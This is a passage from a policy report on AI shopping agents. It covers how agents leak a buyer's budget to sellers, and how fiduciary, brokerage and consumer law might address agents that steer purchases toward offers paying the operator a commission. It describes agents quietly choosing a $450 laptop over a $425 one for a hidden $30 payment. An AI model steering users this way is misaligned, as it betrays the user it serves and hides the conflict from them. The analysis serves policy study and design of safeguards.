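The way the agent shopped revealed the buyer's means. The student's agent deliberated over a $40 difference, while the audiophile's asked about technical details and did not object to a price of $399.99. Removing the words "grad student" from the conversation changed little because these habits remained. Individual estimates were still rough. Only 58 per cent of those based on a description were within a quarter of the target, compared with 36 per cent of those for secret budgets.

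All the agents were copies of one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which may interpret its own portrayal of a student more easily than a different model's. The targets were also the researchers' labels, so the experiment shows only that a reader can recover the type of buyer the agent was portraying. It doesn't show that a reader can recover what real people would pay. The seller also did not use the estimates to raise prices.

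Alavi and Nozari conclude that better prompts cannot stop this leak. Their evidence is weaker on that point, because they told only the agents with a dollar budget to keep it secret. They did not test an agent that had a description of the buyer and was told to shop without revealing the buyer's means. Their results also suggest giving the agent a budget and the product requirements but leaving out the buyer's personal background. The agent would then have less information for choices that depend on taste.

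The paper proposes three other defences but tests none of them. An intermediary could turn the user's description into a generic query before it reaches the agent that talks to sellers. The agent could present a different persona in each session. Or a service could pool many buyers so that no seller can link a conversation to a person.

An agent that uses formal proofs gives away less information if it proves one property instead of revealing its whole objective. The user needs evidence that commissions carry no weight in that objective, while the seller needs to know only that the user has authorised the order and that the payment will go through. The zero-knowledge proof of a spending limit described earlier would confirm the authorisation without revealing the limit. Jin and colleagues also cite systems that use attestation to certify a single property of a model, such as its fairness.

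Even a yes-or-no answer reveals something. A seller that can ask again at different prices can halve the possible range each time, so seven answers are enough to find a limit to the nearest dollar within a $128 range. The agent should therefore give such a proof only once, for a final price. *Conditional Recall* (2025) discusses one-time programs, which run once and then delete their secrets. It also describes agents in trusted hardware that examine confidential information and delete it if there is no deal.

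Both sides could also put their limits into the same trusted environment and let a program set the price. *NDAI Agreements* (2025) analyses this kind of arrangement, in which each party learns no more about the other's private information than the final result reveals. The result can still reveal a party's exact limit. For example, if the program splits the difference between the buyer's limit of $500 and the seller's minimum of $400, the seller can work out the $500 from the $450 price and its own minimum. If the seller instead names one price and the program answers only yes or no, the seller learns from a sale only that the buyer's limit was at least that price.

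These proofs don't hide what the agent reveals in conversation, so it should tell sellers as little as the task allows. To buy a specific laptop model, it only needs to ask for the price, stock and delivery date, and it can compare the offers where sellers can't read its reasoning.

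## What fiduciary and brokerage rules achieve among humans

Bonds, rebates and mandates protect a user only if the operator agrees to them. Legal duties can apply without any special promise, and US law imposes several kinds on people who buy, sell or invest for others. Suppose a human buying agent finds the laptop, picks the $450 offer and receives $30 from the seller. Whether the agent may keep the $30 depends on whether it owes the duties of a full fiduciary, a securities broker or an estate agent.

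### The duties of an agent

The usual reference for these duties is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that judges often follow although it is not a statute. It defines agency as a fiduciary relationship in which one person agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control (American Law Institute, *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts*, 2006).

Not everyone who does a job for a customer is an agent in this sense. *Disloyal Agents* (DeMott 2007) explains that an agent has the power to affect the principal's legal relations, for example by making a contract that binds the principal. A garage mechanic or an architect would not normally qualify. A person who can place the laptop order qualifies, but someone who only recommends a laptop may not. Kleinberger's agency law textbook (2011) says that a computer program cannot be an agent at all, a problem discussed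 in the next section.

*Agency Actions*, a chapter of a guide for litigators, lists the agent's duties as care, loyalty, obedience and full disclosure. For the laptop they mean roughly this:

| Duty | What the agent must do | In the laptop purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the job | Take no payment from a seller, and do not tell sellers about the $500 limit |
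| Care | Work as competently and diligently as such agents normally do | Compare several shops and read the delivery terms |
| Obedience | Stay within the authority given and follow lawful instructions | Buy the named model for less than $500 |
| Disclosure | Tell the principal the facts that matter to the decision | Report the $425 offer |

The $450 purchase satisfies the duty of obedience, because it is under the limit, but breaches the duty of loyalty. An agent who hands part of the search to an assistant remains responsible to the principal for what the assistant does.

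An agent may not acquire a material benefit from a third party in connection with the principal's transactions, even if the payment costs the principal nothing. If the agent had bought the $425 laptop and accepted $30 from that seller afterwards, the user would have paid the best price and the agent would still have breached its duty. A court therefore does not have to work out whether the payment changed the agent's choice, which is the hard part of testing an AI agent for steering.

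The principal can consent to conduct that would otherwise be disloyal. Under the Restatement, the agent must obtain that consent in good faith, disclose every fact that would reasonably affect the principal's judgment and deal fairly. The consent must also cover a specific transaction, or a type of transaction expected in the ordinary course of the relationship. A line in the small print saying "we may receive payments from partners" would probably not be enough. It would be different if the agent said, "The second shop will pay me $30, and the first sells the same laptop for $425," but few users would then agree to the $450 purchase.

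Some areas of law give people more freedom to remove these duties. In Delaware, for example, the members of a limited liability company can eliminate its managers' fiduciary duties in their operating agreement.

If an agent breaches the duty of loyalty, a court can order compensation for the user's loss, here $25. It can also order disgorgement, which takes the $30 from the agent whether or not the user lost anything. The agent may also have to give up the fee the user paid, and the user may be able to cancel the purchase.

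A 1952 Minnesota case, *Tarnowski v. Resop*, shows how these remedies combine. A man hired an agent to investigate a jukebox business he was thinking of buying. The agent vouched for the business and secretly took $2,000 from its sellers. The buyer cancelled the purchase and recovered money from the sellers, but the state's supreme court held that he could still claim the agent's $2,000.

Such remedies help only people who discover the payment and find it worth suing over, and few would sue for $30. Taking away the profit deters an agent only if detection is certain, as the earlier arithmetic on penalties showed.

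### Brokers and agents for both sides

Many people who advise on purchases owe less than a full fiduciary duty. For years, US securities brokers only had to give "suitable" advice, a standard that ideas42's *Redefining Suitable Financial Advice* (2018) calls vague. The $450 laptop would easily meet that standard because it meets the user's needs and is under the limit.

In June 2019, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) replaced this standard for brokers' recommendations to ordinary investors with Regulation Best Interest. An early draft of *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* summarises the regulation as forbidding advisers to put their own interests above investors'. Brokers have had to comply since June 2020. They may still earn commissions but must disclose them. Disclosure alone does not satisfy the regulation, so brokers must also take care over each recommendation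 and keep written policies for dealing with conflicts.

When it adopted the regulation, the SEC said that a broker choosing between identical securities should not recommend the more expensive one. This applies only to products that the broker offers, so in the laptop case, a firm that sells only the second shop's laptops could disclose this restriction and recommend the $450 one. The duty also generally ends with the recommendation, so the broker need not tell the customer if the price drops the next day.

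Once a customer has decided what to buy, the broker owes a duty of best execution. A rule of FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, requires the broker to use reasonable diligence to find the best market for the order. *Can Brokers Have It All?* (Battalio, Corwin and Jennings, 2016) quotes an earlier notice that bars brokers from letting payments for sending orders to a particular market interfere with this duty. The SEC proposed its own best-execution rule in December 2022 but withdrew it in June 2025.

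Best execution suits the laptop purchase because the two offers are for the same machine. It would not help a user who asked for "a good laptop", since the agent could recommend a different model on which it earned more.

Real-estate agents sometimes act for both the buyer and the seller of a house, which is called dual agency. The Restatement allows this if the agent deals fairly and in good faith with both sides, tells each that it also represents the other, and discloses whatever else would reasonably affect their judgment. The last requirement is hard to meet in a negotiation, because the seller would want to know the buyer's limit, which the buyer has told the agent in confidence. States that permit dual agency commonly let the agent keep such limits private, but then neither side has an adviser who can press for a better price. Colorado and Florida forbid dual agency, though both let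 a broker assist the two sides without being the agent of either.

Here is how each standard would treat a person who chose the laptop:

| Standard | Could the person keep the $30? | Could the person pick the $450 offer? |
|---|---|---|
| Full fiduciary duty | Only with the user's informed consent | Only for a reason that benefits the user, or with informed consent |
| Suitability | Yes | Yes |
| Regulation Best Interest | Yes, after disclosing it | Not if the firm also offers the $425 laptop |
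| Best execution | Yes, if it does not affect where the order goes | Not if reasonable diligence would have found the $425 offer |
| Dual agency | Yes, if the user knows about it and agrees | Yes, if the user agrees after hearing about the cheaper offer |

Since 2024, a settlement by the National Association of Realtors has also required the US estate agents it covers to sign a written agreement with a buyer before showing them a home. The agreement must state the agent's pay, and the agent may not accept more than that from any source. A similar rule for the laptop purchase would let the seller pay the agent's agreed fee but not add to it.

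### What agents do when their interests differ

Estate agents' pay gives them little reason to hold out for the last few thousand dollars. If an agent keeps 1.5 per cent of the price, an extra $10,000 brings the agent only $150, and the client receives most of the rest. The agent may have to do several more weekends of viewings to get that higher price.

*Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed* (Levitt and Syverson, 2008) compares homes that real estate agents sold for clients with homes they sold for themselves. The data covered nearly 100,000 sales in the suburbs of Chicago, including about 3,300 of agents' own homes. After adjusting for the homes' recorded features, the paper found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7 per cent more ($11,100 on a $300,000 house) and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer.

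Agents' own homes may also be better in ways that the records do not show, but that would not obviously explain why Levitt and Syverson found larger gaps where agents had a greater information advantage over their clients. The result suggests that a duty of loyalty does little to prevent weak effort. Weak effort involves no secret payment that could be discovered, and an agent who advises a client to accept an early offer can usually give a plausible reason.

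Financial advisers have a more direct incentive, since they earn more from some products than from others. For *The Market for Financial Advice*, Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent trained auditors on nearly 300 visits to advisers in the Boston area, posing as clients with different portfolios. One portfolio reflected a habit of chasing funds with high recent returns, which can earn an adviser fees. Others, such as a well-diversified portfolio of index funds with very low charges, were against the adviser's interests.

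An impartial adviser would have discouraged the first portfolio and largely left the index funds alone. Instead, the advisers tended to encourage chasing returns, and they pushed actively managed funds with higher fees even to clients who already held cheap, diversified portfolios. Some may have sincerely believed in active management, so the audit does not show that they knew their advice was bad, but a client who followed it would pay the extra fees either way.

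ideas42, a research organisation that worked on the audit, puts the cost of conflicted financial advice in the United States at $17 billion a year and the loss to investors at about 1 per cent of returns. The audit did not measure this. The same figure appears in a 2015 report by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which applied a loss of one percentage point a year to about $1.7 trillion of retirement savings, so it is a rough extrapolation.

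Honest advisers may not drive less scrupulous ones out of the market. In written evidence to a US House committee, Schoar warned that when many customers know little about finance, less scrupulous advisers can win them over with exaggerated claims.

### Routing orders for a rebate

Battalio and colleagues studied a conflict that resembles the laptop case more closely. An investor places a limit order, which is an order to buy a share at or below a stated price, or to sell at or above it. The broker can send the order to any of several exchanges. Many exchanges pay the broker a rebate for a limit order that waits there, and charge whoever trades against it a fee. Most ordinary investors pay their broker a fixed commission and never receive the rebate.

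The exchange with the highest rebate is often a bad place to leave an order waiting. Suppose two exchanges each show an order to buy the same share at $20. Sellers go first to the exchange that charges them the lower fee. If the price then rises, the order on the high-rebate exchange, which charges sellers more, may never trade, and the investor misses the purchase.

The researchers examined the routing reports that ten well-known brokers had to publish for the last quarter of 2012. Four of the brokers seemed to route orders to maximize their own revenue. They sold orders for immediate trading to market makers, which are firms that trade with customers from their own inventory, and sent limit orders only to market makers or to the exchanges that paid the highest rebates.

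To see whether this hurts investors, the researchers searched an investment bank's records for orders for the same share at the same price, waiting on different exchanges at the same moment. They then checked which order traded first. Orders on the exchange with the lower fee traded first more often in nearly every comparison. They also traded in more favourable conditions.

These pairs might have been unusual because the bank's software had decided when to place orders on several exchanges at once, so the researchers repeated the analysis on a broad sample of trades. They again found worse results at exchanges with higher fees and rebates. Markets Media's *Quantifying the cost of maker taker markets* objects that such studies look only at the trade itself. Brokers also absorb exchange fees that they could have passed on to customers. The objection is fair for any estimate of investors' total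 loss, because a rebate may help pay for lower commissions. But the rebate is still not a good reason to choose an exchange, and customers cannot easily tell how much of it they get back.

### Whether a stricter duty changes conduct

These studies show that conflicts affect advice, but not whether a stronger duty would improve it. The best evidence on this comes from annuities, contracts in which a saver pays an insurer and later receives an income. Annuities are complicated, and insurers typically pay brokers more for selling expensive ones. Egan, Ge and Tang (2022), in *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty*, found that sales of variable annuities, whose value depends on investments, were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'. If an agent weighed dollars in that ratio when buying the laptop, a commission of just over $6.25 would outweigh the $25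 price difference.

The US Department of Labor tried to change this by requiring brokers who advise on retirement accounts to act as fiduciaries. According to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*, the department proposed a rule in April 2015 and issued the final version a year later, but a federal appeals court struck it down in 2018. Judges in Texas suspended a successor rule in 2024 before it took effect.

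The 2016 rule nevertheless coincided with a 52 per cent fall in sales of high-expense variable annuities between the first quarters of 2015 and 2016. Sales of all variable annuities fell by 19 per cent over the same period, from $32 billion to $26 billion. Egan and colleagues also found that sales became more sensitive to expenses after the proposal. Firms apparently began to adapt while the rule was only a proposal, perhaps because they expected it to take effect and needed time to change their product ranges.

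Other events could explain part of a before-and-after difference like this one, but they would have had to hit expensive annuities much harder than cheap ones. Some of the savers who would have made up the missing $6 billion in sales may have moved to better investments, and others may have gone without advice. The sales totals do not show how many did each.

*Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) compares sales of deferred annuities, which start paying out at a later date, on either side of state borders. Court decisions in some states hold that brokers owe their clients a fiduciary duty, while brokers in other states have no such duty. Advisers whom federal law treats as fiduciaries everywhere served as a comparison group, since the state rules should affect them less. The data came from a single company, which Retirement Income Journal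 places among the five largest in the market.

Supporters of fiduciary duty think it makes distorted advice more expensive to give, so clients earn better net returns. Critics think it adds paperwork and other fixed costs without changing the advice. Bhattacharya and colleagues set out both views in a 2020 presentation.

Both were partly right, since the duty raised risk-adjusted returns by 0.25 percentage points a year but reduced the number of affected firms entering the market by 16 per cent. In their model, Bhattacharya and colleagues attribute these effects to both higher fixed costs and a higher cost of giving bad advice. In simulations, they found that a stricter duty, such as a federal one, could improve advice further but would reduce the number of firms.

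If $100,000 grows at 4.25 per cent a year instead of 4 per cent, it is worth about $10,800 more after 20 years. That extra quarter of a percentage point benefits savers who still get advice. The study measures the returns on annuities that people bought, so it does not measure how much anybody lost by not finding an adviser. The remaining firms could take on more clients, so 16 per cent fewer entrants does not mean that 16 per cent of savers went unserved, but savers with small accounts would probably be the first to notice a shortage.

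Together, the two studies are fairly good evidence that a fiduciary duty changes what brokers sell. Both concern annuities, where the conflict of interest is large and a product's charges are on record. The effect could be smaller for a $500 purchase, because hardly anyone would sue over it.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Several of these standards allow a conflict if the agent discloses it. Disclosure can backfire, though it is easy and seems hard to object to. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each person received a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the estimate was accurate. Others earned more when it was high, and the researchers disclosed this incentive to half of the estimators paired with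 them.

Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those with an undisclosed conflict suggested about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Disclosure made the estimators more sceptical, but not by enough to offset the extra $4. Their final estimates averaged about $14 when the adviser had no conflict, $17 when the conflict was undisclosed and $18 when it was disclosed.

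The researchers suggest two reasons. Advisers may exaggerate because they expect people to discount their advice, and they may feel freer to mislead someone who has been warned. A follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), again found that disclosure could make advice more biased and leave the people who relied on it worse off.

Other experiments have not found this harm. In *Disclosing advisor's interests neither hurts nor helps* (2013), Ismayilov and Potters found that deceptive advice and mistrust were equally common with and without disclosure. The advisers did not think disclosure made deception more acceptable. Disclosure therefore causes this harm in some settings but not in all.

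Disclosure can also put pressure on the client. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest, but sometimes felt more obliged to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that they thought the adviser corrupt. This pressure weakened when someone else disclosed the conflict, or when people could decide in private or change their minds later. A cooling-off period may therefore help a client more than a longer disclosure statement.

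The most encouraging result comes from *Nothing to Declare* (2014), in which Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept an incentive that would conflict with their clients' interests. When advisers had to disclose their choice, more of them turned the incentive down, and their advice improved. The advisers in Cain and colleagues' experiment could not refuse the conflict.

In the laptop example, requiring the agent to disclose the $30 would probably help most if it led the agent to refuse the money or pass it on to the user. If the agent keeps the money, the user has to guess how much to distrust the recommendation, so the earlier mandate's requirement to show the cheapest offer would help more than disclosure.

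### What enforcement depends on

Best execution is one of the easier duties to enforce because brokers leave detailed records. In December 2020, the SEC accused the brokerage Robinhood of misleading customers about its income from payments for order flow and of failing to seek best execution. The SEC calculated that worse prices had cost customers $34.1 million, after subtracting the commissions they had saved. Robinhood paid $65 million to settle without admitting or denying the findings.

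An individual customer could hardly have made that calculation, because it takes records of many orders and of the prices available when each order arrived. The regulator can also compare prices because identical shares trade elsewhere at the same moment. Such comparisons also allowed Battalio and colleagues to study routing, and they identified the suspicious brokers from reports the SEC required brokers to publish.

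Such records are useful only if they separate the cases that matter. The SEC later proposed that brokers report separately on limit orders that could trade immediately and those that would have to wait. Exchanges usually pay a rebate on waiting orders, so a total that mixes the two kinds can hide how a broker handles them. The SEC adopted changes to the reports in 2018, and its final rule also covers payment for order flow.

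Licensing gives regulators and employers a person to hold responsible. A US securities broker has to register, and the public can look up complaints and disciplinary actions under the broker's name. The employing firm must supervise the broker and can be punished for failing to, which gives it a reason to look for problems before a customer complains.

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) found that about 7 per cent of US financial advisers had a record of misconduct. Roughly half of advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44 per cent of those found another job in the industry within a year. Past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit misconduct. A public record is therefore a useful warning, but some firms hire advisers despite it and many customers probably never check it.

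Estate agents also have licences, supervising brokers and public records of every sale, yet they got higher prices for their own homes than for their clients'. The client has no comparable transaction to judge the price against, because a house sells only once and nobody can say for certain what it would have fetched if the agent had waited another 9.5 days.

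## Where fiduciary duty fits AI agents badly

A human buying agent who takes a secret $30 payment makes the choice, breaches the duty of loyalty and keeps the money. When an AI agent buys the $450 laptop, software makes the choice but a company keeps the $30, so a user who wants it back first has to establish who owed them loyalty.

AI software cannot owe a fiduciary duty because it is not a legal person, so it cannot agree to act for anyone, and it has no assets with which to pay a judgment. Nor does the duty pass automatically to the company behind the software. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, argue that common law is unlikely to impose it on the company, because agency requires the principal to control the agent's actions directly. A user who types one sentence into a shopping service has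 little control over the company that runs it. The company must also have agreed to act for the user, and the consumer terms described earlier contain no such promise.

*Agents Aren't Agents*, an anonymous position paper, uses four examples to show how much depends on the arrangement:

| What the user does | Legal position, in the paper's view |
|---|---|
| Asks ChatGPT to find the cheapest flights | No agency, because ChatGPT takes no action that affects anyone else |
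| Asks an airline's own AI agent to book a flight | The user is a third party dealing with the airline |
| Lets the coding tool Cursor update their blog | No agency, because Cursor acts under the user's name |
| Hires a literary agency that uses AI to pitch a manuscript | The literary agency is the user's agent |

A service that orders a laptop is like Cursor if it works through the user's own shop accounts. If it instead advertises itself as the user's buyer and deals with sellers in its own name, it is more like the literary agency, and the company would be responsible for whatever its software did. An operator can therefore affect its legal position by how it describes and builds the service.

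It can also narrow the duty by contract, which courts generally allow if the principal consents. Legislatures have prevented this in some trades. California, for example, licenses talent agencies and forbids them to split fees with the employers who hire their clients. Without such a statute, users mostly depend on operators accepting the duty voluntarily.

### Stanford's proposal and fiduciary design

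Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on both the developer and the operator. It would include at least four obligations:

1. Disclose any commercial relationship that could influence the agent, such as a referral fee.
2. Do not let the agent steer users towards the company's own products or partners in ways that materially undermine their interests.
3. Use data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gives informed consent to another use.
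4. Obtain the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, for example in financial services.

In the laptop case, the operator would have to disclose the $30 and probably could not let the agent choose the $450 offer, though it might argue that $25 is not a material loss. The operator also could not study its users' purchases to tell sellers what buyers will pay. Genasci Smith and colleagues compare this to a lawyer trading shares on a client's information, which breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client loses nothing.

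The duty would apply only when an agent acts with authority that the user has delegated, and only within that task. This limit follows the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA), a US law on workplace benefits that makes a firm a fiduciary only "to the extent" it performs certain functions. It addresses the concern that a developer would owe loyalty to everyone in everything. But the chatbots in the e-book experiment only recommended books and left the choice to the participants, so they might fall outside the duty even though they steered those choices effectively. The proposal would also start with regulated sectors such as health care and finance, so at first it would not cover an agent shopping for a laptop.

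In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) bases the duty on an agent's design instead of on delegation. On this view, a company takes on a fiduciary's responsibilities when it builds a conversational agent that behaves like a human adviser. That would cover the e-book chatbot but perhaps not an agent that works without conversation and returns a receipt. A statute could use both tests, since users can lose money with either kind of agent.

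Erickson's duty is also broader. The agent would not prolong conversations at the expense of the user's mental health, and it might refuse to answer if a conflict of interest were serious enough. Erickson admits that such an agent could become overbearing, for example by refusing to recommend a vape, and suggests that it should usually warn the user and then give the information. For shopping, a duty to do what the user asked is safer than a duty to serve the user's "best interests", because an operator could cite those interests to justify overriding the request.

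Sebastian Benthall and David Shekman's *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) sets out a procedure for designers. The designer studies the context in which the system will work, identifies the principals and assesses their best interests, then makes the system loyal to those interests and as careful as the context requires. In the laptop example, the principal is the buyer, whose interests are mainly price and delivery. Loyalty means giving the commission no weight, and care means searching enough shops.

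The Stanford obligations restrict what a company may do. Benthall and Shekman's procedure would give an auditor a description to test against, covering whom the agent serves and what serving them well means. But it does not supply the legal duty, and a designer paid by the operator might identify the principals or their interests in a way that suits the operator.

### Several principals and one model

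A human agent usually has one principal, or has the consent of each if there are several. An AI agent follows rules from its developer, its operator and its user, and developers generally train it to give the user's instructions the lowest priority of the three. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that undivided loyalty to the user is impossible unless someone overrides the model's safeguards, which would produce an agent that would help its user commit fraud.

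That conclusion is too strong, because human fiduciaries have limits too. A lawyer who refuses to lie for a client is not disloyal. A developer's rule against fraud restricts which tasks the agent will accept, whereas an operator's instruction to favour the second seller distorts a task the agent has already accepted. A duty that covers only accepted tasks can allow the rule and forbid the instruction. The phonograph example from the first section is harder, because an agent that pays more to a seller with good animal-welfare policies does not enrich its developer or operator. Riedl and Desai would still call the agent disloyal. The simplest remedy is to let the user decide whether the agent should consider such values.

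One model may also serve both the buyer and the seller, as could happen when a ChatGPT user talks to a sponsored agent. A conflict arises if one company holds both sides' secrets, or earns more when the seller gets a higher price. Using the same model on both sides is not in itself dual agency, because two copies share their weights but neither has access to what a user told the other unless somebody connects them.

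An operator can reduce this conflict by separating the two functions. It can keep the user's data away from the seller's agent, charge sellers a flat fee instead of a share of each sale, and have different teams write the two system prompts. Law firms and banks use similar barriers between clients. The user cannot see such a barrier, so someone independent has to check it. Separation also does not remove a preference the model acquired in training, because both copies would have it.

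### Preferences the user never stated

When instructions are incomplete, agency law gives an agent implied authority to do what it reasonably understands the task to require. Riedl and Desai give the example of a principal who wants a document delivered by 10 a.m. for no more than $100. The US Postal Service charges $75 and UPS $95. If the Postal Service has been unreliable lately, an agent who chooses UPS has probably acted within its authority. An agent who spends $150 may have to pay the extra $50 itself.

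The same freedom can hide steering, because an operator paid by UPS could give the same reason for the same choice. Courts can ask what a human agent honestly believed at the time, but a language model's explanation of its choice may not describe what caused the choice. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US law firm, gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive one than expected. The user never defined "good", so it is hard to say that the agent exceeded its instructions.

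A statute could deal with this by shifting the burden of proof to the operator when its agent passes over a cheaper offer for one that pays the operator. The operator would then have to show that the reason came from the user's instructions or past choices. An operator that received no such payment would get the benefit of the doubt. The rule would give operators a reason to ask users what they want and record the answers, though it would not settle what a user wanted.

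### Millions of small harms and no human intention

Genasci Smith and colleagues concede that private lawsuits would not enforce the duty well. Users cannot see when an agent is steering them, and the damages are usually too small to justify a case. They propose that companies report harmful incidents to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer regulator. A company would report an agent that deleted a user's emails against instructions, but it might not report one that quietly bought the more expensive laptop, because it would have to look for the steering and then call it an incident.

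Audits by a regulator suit small, repeated harms better because they don't depend on a user complaining. The regulator could demand the ranking code, the contracts with sellers and a sample of purchases, and then run the paired tests described earlier with the commissions switched off. It would need staff who can do this and a legal right to the data.

Intention is a problem for some legal claims but not all. *Agents Aren't Agents* notes that the same harmful output could come from insufficient testing, a risk the company knowingly took, or a deliberate trade-off, and that outsiders can rarely tell which. Employers are liable for employees' wrongs only within the scope of the job, so courts ask whether an employee was pursuing personal ends. That question makes little sense for software, and the paper concludes that the company should answer for all its agent's deviations.

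The rule against secret profits does not depend on intention. Applying it to a company would require proof of the $30 payment and the company's role in the purchase. Where intention matters, a court can examine the people who wrote the system prompt and negotiated with the sellers. *Agents Aren't Agents* warns that companies under threat of liability may discard logs or split their systems across jurisdictions and technical layers, so a statute should also specify which records they must keep.

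A case against Charles Schwab shows how this can work. Its automated investment adviser charged no advisory fee but kept part of each portfolio in cash, which Schwab's bank lent out at a profit. In 2022, the SEC accused three Schwab subsidiaries of failing to disclose that, by their own analysis, this cash would leave clients worse off in most market conditions. The subsidiaries paid $187 million to settle without admitting or denying the findings. The software's motives were irrelevant because the company had recorded the effect of holding the cash. However, the subsidiaries already owed clients a fiduciary duty as registered investment advisers, and a shopping service normally has no such duty.

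### The information-fiduciary debate

The dispute over whether technology companies can be fiduciaries predates AI agents. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that companies which collect sensitive data from their users should owe them duties like a doctor's or lawyer's. He argued that users have to trust these companies because they cannot monitor them, and that the companies invite that trust. His other reason was that, although the US Constitution limits the government's power to restrict speech, the law has long stopped professionals from using their clients' secrets against them.

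The duties proposed for online companies were weaker than a doctor's. A company could still earn money from advertising as long as it did not betray or manipulate the people whose data it held.

Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen attacked the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). Their main objections were:

- Directors of companies such as Facebook already owe duties to shareholders, whose interests often conflict with users'.
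- A doctor's income does not depend on exploiting patients' attention, while an advertising platform's business model does depend on exploiting its users'.
- A duty weak enough to leave that business model alone would be too vague to change much.
- The proposal could distract lawmakers from reducing the platforms' market power.

Balkin replied that a company's duty to its shareholders has never entitled it to break the law, so a statutory duty to users would take priority. This is legally convincing, and Genasci Smith and colleagues add that duties to patients and clients already coexist with duties to shareholders in health care and finance. But a board would still have an incentive to look for the most profitable conduct that the letter of the duty allows.

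The objection that a duty of loyalty is too vague is weaker for AI agents than for social networks. A social network has no assigned task, so it is hard to say what a loyal news feed would contain. If a shopping agent is told to buy a laptop for the lowest price, an auditor can compare the purchase with that instruction. The objection is stronger when the instruction is itself vague, such as "find me a good holiday".

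The objection about business models applies almost unchanged to AI agents. An operator that depends on sellers' commissions has a conflict of interest in every purchase, and a mild duty of the kind Balkin proposed might let it continue if it disclosed the conflict. The worry about market power applies too. A large company can afford the lawyers and audits that a strict duty requires more easily than a new competitor can, and the annuity study described earlier found that a fiduciary duty reduced the number of firms entering the market.

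Balkin's constitutional argument probably matters less for an agent that buys a laptop, because buying is conduct, which governments can regulate more freely than speech. It could still matter for an agent that only recommends one.

### Consumer law, contract and competition instead

Ordinary consumer law does not require anyone to prove a relationship of trust. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive practices, and its endorsement guidelines call for disclosure of connections that might affect an endorsement's credibility. Genasci Smith and colleagues discuss cases against AI companies, but these concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its "AI lawyer", rather than conflicts of interest. They think the FTC could treat hidden self-preferencing as unfair, but whether it will is unclear.

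An Australian case about the hotel comparison site Trivago resembles the laptop example. Trivago highlighted one offer for each hotel, and its algorithm gave substantial weight to how much the booking site paid Trivago per click. In about two thirds of listings, the highlighted offer was not the cheapest. The Federal Court of Australia found in 2020 that Trivago had misled consumers, and two years later it ordered a penalty of A$44.7 million. The regulator won without needing a fiduciary duty, but it relied partly on Trivago's advertisements, which had presented the site as a way to find cheap rates. An operator that promised less might be harder to catch.

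The UK Supreme Court made a similar distinction in August 2025. Car dealers had arranged loans for their customers and taken commissions from the lenders without properly disclosing them. The court held that the dealers owed no fiduciary duty, because they were pursuing their own interest in selling cars and had never undertaken to put it aside. One buyer still won under consumer credit law, partly because the commission was 55 per cent of the total charge for credit. A shop's own AI assistant would probably owe no fiduciary duty for the same reason, but that defence would be harder to use for an independent agent that promises to act only for the buyer.

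The Trivago and Schwab cases concern automated systems much simpler than an agent built on a language model, but they show that a court or regulator can deal with a program's conflict of interest by holding the company that runs it responsible.

Contract and payment rules help mainly with visible mistakes. A bank can reverse a card payment if an agent buys the wrong item, which Riedl and Desai count as protection against errors. In the $450 purchase, the user has no reason to ask for a reversal, because the right laptop arrived at a price within the limit. Riedl and Desai also think that good industry practice might make rigid regulation unnecessary. They cite eBay, which spent almost $20 million a year fighting counterfeits and then defeated a lawsuit by the jeweller Tiffany. But Tiffany could recognise a fake and afford to sue, while someone buying one laptop can't recognise a disloyal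 purchase or afford to sue over it.

Competition would work if users could identify loyal agents and switch to them. The Open Markets Institute wants competition and interoperability alongside fiduciary duties, and says policymakers must at least ensure that users understand when an agent is working for a corporation. A label disclosing this would cost little and would not require a court to define loyalty, but users would learn from it only which agents to distrust, not how much to distrust them.

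A strict duty could leave some users worse off. Davis Wright Tremaine expects that it could push providers away from advertising towards subscriptions and flat fees. Suppose a free agent costs its user $25 each time it steers a purchase, and a loyal one costs $10 a month. The subscription costs $120 a year, so it saves money only if the free agent would have steered at least five purchases that year. Someone who uses an agent once a year is better off with the free one, and someone who cannot afford $10 a month may lose access.

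A ban on commissions that affect an agent's choice would cost operators less than a ban on all seller-funded services, because they could still sell clearly separate ads, or pass commissions on to users and charge a small fee. A law could also exempt services that openly call themselves sales assistants, as long as they do not claim to work for the buyer.

### The AI AGENT Act

The most direct US proposal comes from Senator Mark Warner, who published a discussion draft on 29 June 2026. The Stanford brief still describes it as a draft, but Warner introduced it as S. 5051 on 21 July. The U.S. Senate's record of the *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026* (2026) shows that it was referred to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, where Davis Wright Tremaine describe it as pending.

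The bill would give people the right to have an agent of their choice act for them on large online platforms. The June text (Office of Senator Mark Warner, *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, 2026) defines these platforms as services with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year. Companies offering such agents would have to register with the FTC. The details below come from the June text and may have changed, though Davis Wright Tremaine describes much the same duties in the introduced bill.

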